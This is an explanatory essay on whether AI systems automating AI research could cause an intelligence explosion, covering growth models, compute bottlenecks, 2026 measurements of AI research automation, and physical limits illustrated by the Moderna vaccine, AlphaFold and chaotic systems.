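Erdil had agreed with Patel that a million von Neumanns would raise growth much more than a million people picked at random. The number of ordinary people needed to match one von Neumann depends on the work. One or two might match him at checking invoices, but perhaps no number could match him at inventing a new branch of mathematics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Their main evidence is citation counts, which are an imperfect measure because famous people attract citations. They also mention a 1999 chess game between Kasparov and "the World", in which tens of thousands of people analysed moves suggested by four strong players and voted. Kasparov won, so the crowd's size didn't make up for his greater skill. But it took him four months and 62 moves, and he said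 afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played much closer to his level than most of its members could have alone.

Many attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each one, but not if that chance is extremely low. If each researcher has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in a year, a million of them working independently are almost certain to solve it. If each has a one in a trillion chance, the million together have only about a one in a million chance. Copies of a single system do worse than this calculation suggests, because their attempts are not independent, and an obstacle that stops one copy will often stop the others.

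Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is hard when checking is slow. If the copies propose a million Alzheimer's drugs, the company can afford to test only a few on patients. Choosing those few takes good judgement, and if none of the copies has it, adding more copies won't supply it.

Patel then argued that evolution had not spent long on the abilities that set von Neumann apart from other people, so engineers might be able to take them much further. Erdil agreed that this was worth trying, but saw nothing special about the human level. In his view, a program that learns Go keeps improving and passes the human level at some point along the way.

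If so, developers can measure how far numbers make up for quality. They could give the same unsolved problems to one copy of a new system and to a thousand copies of the previous one, with equal time and equipment. On problems where the thousand older copies did as well, extra labour would be enough to explain the new system's success. If the new system could solve problems that the older copies could not, its developers would still have to explain what it was doing differently.

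## AI improving AI: how far the feedback loop has been specified

A company can also set its artificial researchers to work on AI itself. If they find ways to get more work out of each chip, the company can run more of them, and the larger group can look for further improvements. People have described this feedback loop since Good, but for decades hardly anyone specified how strong it would have to be to cause an explosion. Anders Sandberg, who surveyed mathematical models of rapid technological growth in 2010, complained of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the hardest problem in the subject, because a model seemed to require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a way to bound what they could do.

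Yudkowsky quotes the complaint in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* before asking what returns a system gets from improving its own thinking. He compares the loop to a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. In the first self-sustaining reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

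An intelligence fizzle corresponds to a k below 1. In Yudkowsky's example, a system's gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. In base 10, a million units of work would bring an improvement of 6 units. Adding those 6 units to the original million would raise the improvement to about 6.000003, and further rounds would add practically nothing.

Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds nearly so well. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in, so that evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer hardware could rule some curves out. By 2013 the feedback loop had been described in terms of these returns, but nobody had measured them.

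### A model of the loop

Later researchers simplified the problem by leaving out intelligence. Several recent models instead track efficiency, which is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose the company that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease has AI systems that do AI research as well as its human researchers, and a fixed number of chips to run them on. If efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of these AI researchers. Research labour is therefore proportional to A.

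The model also needs the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when the company's total research input, counted from the beginning, doubles once. A little calculus then gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. As efficiency rises, that rate increases if r is above 1 and decreases if r is below 1.

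The same result follows without calculus. If r = 2, doubling the total research doubles efficiency twice, so one doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the company also has twice as many researchers after each doubling, so the next one takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. The infinite series adds up to about 3.4 years.

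If r = 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. The company has four times as much work to do and only twice as many researchers, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
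| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Improvements get harder to find in every row of the table, but an explosion requires only that this difficulty grow more slowly than the workforce.

This model improves on "AI will improve AI" because it has parts, an order of steps and a number that could turn out to be too low. But it explains only how a company gets more researchers. Ord calls the growth in efficiency a "labour explosion", since the model ends with a vast number of researchers who are no more intelligent than the first ones. He considers it a lower bound on what could happen, because the researchers could work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But he writes that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Sandberg's complaint therefore still applies to claim (b), that the loop leads to systems that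 think far better than people, if "better" refers to the quality of thought.

### How fast do improvements get harder?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easiest ideas are found first and later ones take longer to find. He doubts that AI research is an exception, and he argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones wouldn't help, because easy ideas would be scarce no matter who was looking for them.

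Economists allow for this by splitting r into two parts. One, usually written λ, measures how well research divides among many workers, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Ord's version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so r is λ/β and an explosion requires λ to be larger than β. If λ is 0.75, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the benefit of extra researchers, β has to be less than 0.75. Thorstad's fishing argument shows that β is above zero, but this doesn't show that r is below 1.

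One of his own examples, Moore's law, illustrates the difference. The law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so by the end the same pace took about eighteen times as much research each year. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period, so on these figures r was about 5. If the chips had been doing the research, and every doubling of transistors had doubled their research output, progress would have accelerated sharply.

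The example also corrects an error that Thorstad finds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months assumes that past improvements came from a roughly constant research effort, but that effort grew enormously. In the simple model, Bostrom's assumption makes the growth rate proportional to A. An r of 5 makes it proportional to A^0.8 instead, which still leads to an explosion.

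There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 5 directly to AI research. A better chip design has no effect until someone builds a factory to make the chips, and better software may be harder to find than smaller transistors. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who found it possible that r is high enough for an explosion but thought the evidence imperfect and mixed.

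Past returns may also not last. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was perhaps only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The best transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so Moore's law cannot continue for another 21 doublings in the same way. Ord argues mathematically that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth will become explosive unless one already knows the general shape of the curve. A measured r above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion.

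Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionately more intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

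Ord replies that, at least for games, whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program's rating rises steadily, its odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't help defenders of an intelligence explosion much, because anyone who claims that intelligence will grow a thousandfold has to specify which quantity will grow by that amount.

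### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers test their ideas by training experimental models, which requires chips. If the supply is fixed, adding artificial researchers may only lengthen the wait for chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants to do the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use σ% more computing power per worker. If σ is high, careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments, and if σ is zero, it can't at all.

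With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on computing power K and labour L, the usual formula for research output becomes

output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1. Ten units of labour raise it to 2/1.1, or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to nothing and output approaches 2. An infinite number of researchers would get only twice as much done, because they would still have the same computing power for experiments. The result is very different with a higher elasticity:

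| Labour multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

Any elasticity below 1 limits what labour can achieve alone, but the limit may be high. If σ is 0.8, unlimited labour raises output sixteenfold, and the company could at first do more than a decade's research in a year. But it couldn't sustain an explosion, because once extra labour no longer helps, improvements keep getting harder and growth slows. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1 and a fixed number of chips, an explosion would require improvements to become easier as efficiency rose. They find this implausible, partly because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

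Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how strongly the companies shifted towards computing power as it became much cheaper relative to wages. Their main estimate is 2.58, which would make labour and computing power easy to substitute for each other.

But the largest models also grew, and a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. They now estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

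Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that journalists had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data reveal little about how companies trade such experiments against staff, and the estimate near zero deserves little weight. The main estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether their model allows an explosion. It is also too close to 1 for the data to establish which side is correct.

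Besiroglu gave Patel a historical argument for the importance of computing power. Over about ten years, developers increased the computing power they used for training by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and a major new ability, such as game-playing or fluent language, appeared roughly once every three. He thought the world economy could support only three or four more orders of magnitude, which at the old rate would allow only about one more major ability. But the number of researchers also grew over this period, so we can't tell from the history how much of the progress more thinking could have produced on the old chips.

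The dispute is partly about how small an experiment can be. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in the largest models from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would take. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. But if artificial researchers kept getting better at such predictions, experiments would become less of a bottleneck. Anissimov made the same claim against Kelly, that a better mind needs fewer experiments, and in AI research it is at least possible to test this on a computer.

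### Generation time and ceilings

A company has to design, train and test a new system before it benefits from the improvement. The simple model omits this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better algorithm immediately became a slightly larger workforce. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time, and argues that earlier models of the explosion neglected it.

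Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much a delay in a feedback loop can matter. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor were released late, and without them the neutron multiplication factor, k, would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. Had k been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

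Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only under two conditions. The gains must add up without limit, and the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Generations lasting 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fit into two months, but the total for generations lasting 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number of months. If the generation time stays constant, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, even with enormous improvements in each generation.

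No real loop is likely to meet the condition on generation times. Developing a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but this changes only a small part of its research ability, and Ord expects the gains to run out soon unless the rest of the system improves too.

A minimum generation time prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it may not cause much delay. Suppose r is 2, the first doubling takes a year, and no generation can be shorter than three months. The first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, after which they can't get any shorter. If every later generation still doubles efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes about 49 months, compared with 40 without the minimum. Ord's result is therefore a strong objection to the hyperbolic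 growth that Thorstad attacks, but a weak one to the forecast that a few years of automated research would bring a thousandfold gain.

A ceiling could matter more. In the same example, if existing algorithms are within a factor of thirty of the best possible ones, the process ends after about five doublings, less than three years after it began. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, including the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, and a lack of training data in subjects that people rarely write about. A loop could also stall because of a flaw in the system that started it. Ord criticises the tacit assumption that an explosion would continue until it reached the greatest possible intelligence. The value of r describes only how fast a system approaches the ceiling, so it can't be used to estimate the ceiling's height.

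Ord expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the research, continue for a time at a high but steady percentage rate, and then level off. He adds that rapid progress doesn't require an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### What people measured in 2026

The model assumes that artificial researchers can replace human ones. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests part of this assumption by estimating each system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person and then, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve relating this time to the system's chance of success. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom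 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Time horizons are evidence about how much research labour AI can supply, but only indirect evidence about r, because METR's curve doesn't include the amount of research behind each new system. Equal steps on the curve also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and found that AI systems had almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time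 is fairly secure. It changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. However, a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of more than two.

Ord points out that a time horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. The system would only have become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and it might still be unable to do other kinds.

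Choosing what to work on is one of those other kinds. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

The simple model treats all research labour as the same. If artificial researchers can run experiments but rarely think of a good new method, doubling their number doesn't double the labour that the feedback loop depends on.

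OpenAI has measured more routine work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks, and said that people still decided which ideas to pursue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

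The uneven results matter because the tasks that agents do badly can become a bottleneck. Thorstad cites the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who calculate that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. If OpenAI's agents did 46% of all its research work instantly, which is a generous assumption, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, because the remaining 54% would still take as long as before. Automating the second half of the work would therefore bring a much larger speed-up than automating the first.

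The agents also use the same scarce chips as the experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for the computing their agents use. Unlike human researchers, who need chips only for experiments, agents also need them to think. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

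The most direct evidence about the whole loop comes from confidential data that Anthropic shared with METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that work done by AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

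A doubled rate of progress is good evidence that the loop has begun to operate, which supports claim (a), that AI can do the research that improves AI. But in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the rate of progress, so a company about to reach a ceiling could report the same speed-up as a company at the start of an explosion. Evidence about diminishing returns and computing power would distinguish the two cases, but it is largely missing from the public record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

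Whitfill and Wu hope to measure the elasticity with randomised trials, which an AI company could easily arrange. It could give half of its research teams ten times as much labour by adding agents, and leave every team's computing budget for experiments unchanged. If labour and computing have equal weight and the agents don't duplicate each other's work, those teams should get 1.8 times as much done if the elasticity is 0.5, and 4.3 times as much if it is 2.

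## Physical problems: what thinking can replace and what must be tested

An AI company can run its experiments on chips, but a company that wants to cure a disease or build a fusion reactor also has to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover and builders to finish. On The Technium, Kelly argued that waits like these would stop a superintelligence from solving such problems quickly. He wrote that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works just by reading the scientific literature, or get from past reactor experiments to working fusion in a day. He also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a particle collider.

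These claims are almost certainly true if taken literally, but they are about thinking without new experiments, or about a single day. Someone who forecasts a cure within ten years needs to know how much of the work is thinking, and to what extent better thinking could reduce the rest of the work.

### Faster thinking, same experiments

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and experiments, construction and waiting take up the rest. If thinking becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

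speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up half of a project's time, thinking ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if the thinking became instantaneous, the speed-up would be 2, so a twenty-year project would still take ten years.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if it is instantaneous |
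|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes that the project needs the same experiments however good the thinking is. If better thinking also cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of e, then (1 − p) becomes (1 − p)/e. If p is one half, e is 5 and thinking is instantaneous, the speed-up is 10 instead of 2. Kelly and his critics disagree mainly about how large e could be.

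### The Moderna vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good test because its dates are on record. A Moderna press release gives the early dates, the review *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* gives the date of the first injection, and another review, *SARS-CoV-2*, gives the start of the final trial. Moderna (2020) announced the authorisation.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the start |
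|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists finish the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the first batch for trials | 44 |
| 16 March | US officials announce the first injection of a volunteer | 65 |
| 27 July | The large final trial begins | 198 |
| 18 December | The US regulator, the FDA, authorises emergency use | 342 |

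Design took two of the 342 days. On these dates, p is about 0.6%, and an infinitely fast designer would have brought the vaccine forward by two days. Hoge (2021), Moderna's president, recalled in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* that when he testified the previous July, four days before the final trial began, the company still had no proof that the vaccine worked. It had had the design for six months by then.

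But the design was quick because much of the thinking was already done. Moderna told its shareholders that its scientists had recognised the new virus's similarities to the one that causes MERS, and had drawn on two years of earlier work with government researchers. Since December 2015, Moderna had also run nine trials of similar vaccines with more than 2,000 volunteers. If we counted the project from 2015, thinking would make up a larger share of it, but so would earlier experiments.

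The testing was also much faster than usual, and this owed little to better thinking. New vaccines normally take several years. They go through phase 1 trials, which check safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 trials in thousands. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's auditors, describes how six companies shortened this process:

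- They began phase 3 trials before phase 1 had finished.
- They ran some animal studies at the same time as human trials, or relied on data from similar vaccines.
- They started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked.
- One company reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks, a job that might normally have taken six months.

Two companies told GAO that vaccine makers usually do one step at a time partly to avoid spending money on a vaccine that fails. The US government removed much of this worry by committing about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The US health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* says the programme ran steps simultaneously instead of dropping them, which increased the financial risk but not the risk from the product. Part of the usual wait therefore exists to save money, and anyone with enough money can shorten it.

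Money could not shorten some parts of the trial. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA based its decision on a median of two months of follow-up. The dosing interval and the follow-up together account for nearly three of the five months between the start of phase 3 and authorisation.

Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. Early monitoring found 2.5 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gives 30,000 doses has about a 7% chance of including even one such reaction, so doctors could measure the rate only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

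COVID-19 was also an unusually favourable case. The vaccine was about 95% effective, the disease was common, and people who caught it fell ill within days. With a disease as slow as Alzheimer's, a company could overlap its trials and start manufacturing early but would still wait a long time for results.

### Protein folding

In 2008, Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI would "crack the protein folding problem for artificial proteins in a few more hours". A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, often because they must grow a crystal of the protein before X-rays can reveal its structure.

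In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted shapes from the order alone. In a blind test against structures that laboratories had found but not yet published, it came close to experimental accuracy for about two-thirds of the proteins. It works roughly like this:

1. AlphaFold searches databases for related proteins in other species.
2. It compares them to find positions that tend to change together. If a change at position 20 usually comes with a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would otherwise spoil the fit.
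3. A neural network, trained on known structures, turns these clues into estimates of how the parts of the chain lie in relation to each other, and then into a three-dimensional shape, which it refines several times.
4. The network also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

One prediction takes minutes or hours, which is about the timing Kelly ridiculed, so he was wrong to treat it as obviously absurd for this step. But AlphaFold's training data included about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive since 1971. At the common estimate of $100,000 each, these would have cost about $17 billion. The clues from other species came from databases of genetic sequences, which also took decades of laboratory work.

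AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures, over a thousand for each experimental one it learned from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce as many. The 80 years looks far too low. Laboratories add only about 15,000 structures a year, and at that rate they would need about 13,000 years. But nobody would have paid for most of those experiments. Many of the proteins are closely related, and AlphaFold's predictions are high-confidence for only about 58% of the amino acids in human proteins.

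MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, not how it folds, and that experiments reveal details that matter for drugs, such as how other molecules attach to the protein. A 2024 version of AlphaFold also predicts many of these attachments. But a drug that fits its target perfectly can still damage the liver, or the target may have little to do with the disease.

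The AI in the scenario also had to design new proteins, not just predict their structures. Designing a protein means finding a chain that performs a desired function, and AI can now do some of this. DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, 88% of its designs for one viral protein worked, but none did for TNF-alpha, a protein involved in arthritis. Its developers needed those tests to tell which designs were good.

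Thinking could replace so many experiments in this case because people had already done many similar ones and recorded the results in the same form. Research on ageing has no comparable archive, which would be a record of 170,000 treatments and how long each patient lived.

### Getting more from each experiment

Anissimov was right that a better mind can need far fewer experiments, as a puzzle shows. Suppose one of 1,000 chemical samples is contaminated, and a week-long test can detect the contamination even in a mixture. Testing one sample at a time could take 999 weeks. A better chemist numbers the samples in binary, using ten digits that are each 0 or 1, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second contains a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each mixture's result gives one digit of the contaminated sample's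 number. The ten tests can run at once, so the chemist has the answer in a week.

But no intelligence could reliably do it with nine tests of this kind, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations. Nor could it get the answer before the week was over. In real experiments, the results are also noisy, and the true explanation may not be among the possibilities the scientist listed.

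Parallel tests can save far more time when most attempts fail. Suppose each new Alzheimer's drug has a 10% chance of working and a trial takes five years. A company that tests one drug after another will need ten trials on average, or fifty years. If it tests twenty at once, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works within five years. This result depends heavily on the assumed 10%. Between 2002 and 2012, companies tested 244 Alzheimer's compounds in clinical trials, and regulators approved one. At that rate, twenty trials would have only an 8% chance of finding a drug that works. The drugs may also fail together if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of the disease, and when the trials run simultaneously, researchers can't use the results of one to design the next.

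Simulation could replace some experiments. Kelly anticipated this argument and objected that people would still have to check a simulation against the real process, which takes as long as the process itself. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov accepts the need for checks but points out that once scientists have verified part of a model, they can run it at any speed and as often as they like. Engineers use models this way to design bridges, and they rarely need to build the same bridge twice.

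Fusion, one of Kelly's own examples, includes some problems that can largely be solved in simulation and others that need physical tests. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained an AI system in a simulator to control the magnets that hold hot plasma in place, and the system then worked on a real machine. Physicists know the relevant equations well enough to build a useful simulator. They know much less about how the walls of a power plant would withstand years of neutron bombardment. A more intense neutron source could do the same damage sooner, but someone has to build it first. A human body is harder to simulate than the plasma or the walls, because nobody has equations for most of what happens in it.

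Anissimov also suggests that people may not need to understand everything they want to fix. Doctors might treat ageing by repairing damage faster than it builds up, without learning exactly how each cell ages. This would require fewer experiments to understand cells, but finding out whether treated people live longer would take just as long.

### How much data does learning take?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI learns slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could expand testing on public roads only as fast as was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on how fast AI can gain knowledge that depends on experiments with people, such as drug trials.

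The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so any universal limit on how fast driving can be learned must be very high. The project concludes that the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and it sees no reason why future systems could not match or surpass people.

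This is a good reply to anyone who treats twenty years as a fixed requirement. But a teenager starts with sixteen years of experience of moving objects, other people and probably riding in cars, so the twenty hours are only the last part of the training. An instructor also teaches the learner things that people already know, whereas in research nobody knows the answer yet. If the existing data fit two theories equally well, even a more efficient learner needs a new observation to tell which is true.

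Learning to do something also takes much less data than proving that you can do it safely. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a new kind of car has to cover about 300 million miles without a death before its makers can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe, however quickly the system learned to drive. Counting minor crashes would give an answer sooner, if they predict deadly ones well. Similarly, drug trials exist mainly to convince other people that a drug works, so a system that guessed the right drug on its first attempt would still need a trial.

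### Does more thought always help?

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to include physical limits in their forecast. In their basic model, speeding up progress tenfold takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. They then assume that thinking provides 70% of the input to research, that laboratories and physical labour provide the other 30%, and that only thinking can grow. Under these assumptions, the same speed-up takes about 80 times as much thinking, which AI labour could easily supply if it grew as they expect.

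But their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, which Kelly denies. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking could raise research input only 3.3-fold, the same limit the speed-up formula gives when p is 0.7. After their allowance for duplicated work, progress would be at most about 2.5 times as fast, so no number of AI researchers could make it ten times as fast. They base the 70% on labour's share of research spending, which doesn't determine the elasticity.

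Another defence of the forecast is that a century of progress in a decade is an average over all fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly enough to make it true even if medicine made no progress and people with Alzheimer's disease were no better off.

### Chaotic systems

For some problems, even unlimited thinking and very good data are of little use. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Forecasts are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than guessing the usual weather for the time of year.

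Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the initial measurements are a thousand times more precise than the forecast needs to be. Ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand, so the forecast becomes useless after ten days. Each additional ten days requires measurements another thousand times more precise, so a thirty-day forecast needs measurements a million times more precise than the initial ones. Quantum physics eventually prevents any further gain in precision.

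Chaos also limits what simulation can do for medicine. Modellers usually simplify a brain by treating each nerve cell as a unit with a few properties. Heninger and Johnson report that single nerve cells can behave chaotically. If small differences inside a cell change what it does, the simplified model may fail, and modellers would have to simulate individual proteins, or even atoms. Researchers don't yet know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

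Chaos limits what a superintelligence could foresee more than what it could control. Many useful predictions are still possible. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader replied that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. This is often possible. An insulin pump doesn't need a forecast of a patient's blood sugar a month ahead, because it can measure the sugar every few minutes and adjust the dose. But a plan like this replaces prediction with repeated measurement, so it needs sensors, equipment and time in the real world.

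### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei takes a position between Kelly and the people Kelly was mocking. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has a stake in high expectations of AI, but he trained as a scientist and has worked in biology.

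He borrows a concept from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, the benefit of one more, has become low. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that could limit the benefit:

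- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to follow others.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems are an example.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

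Amodei expects AI systems to find ways around many of these limits over time, so the limits would matter most in the early years. For example, a system might at first have to wait for animal experiments, then invent a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish.

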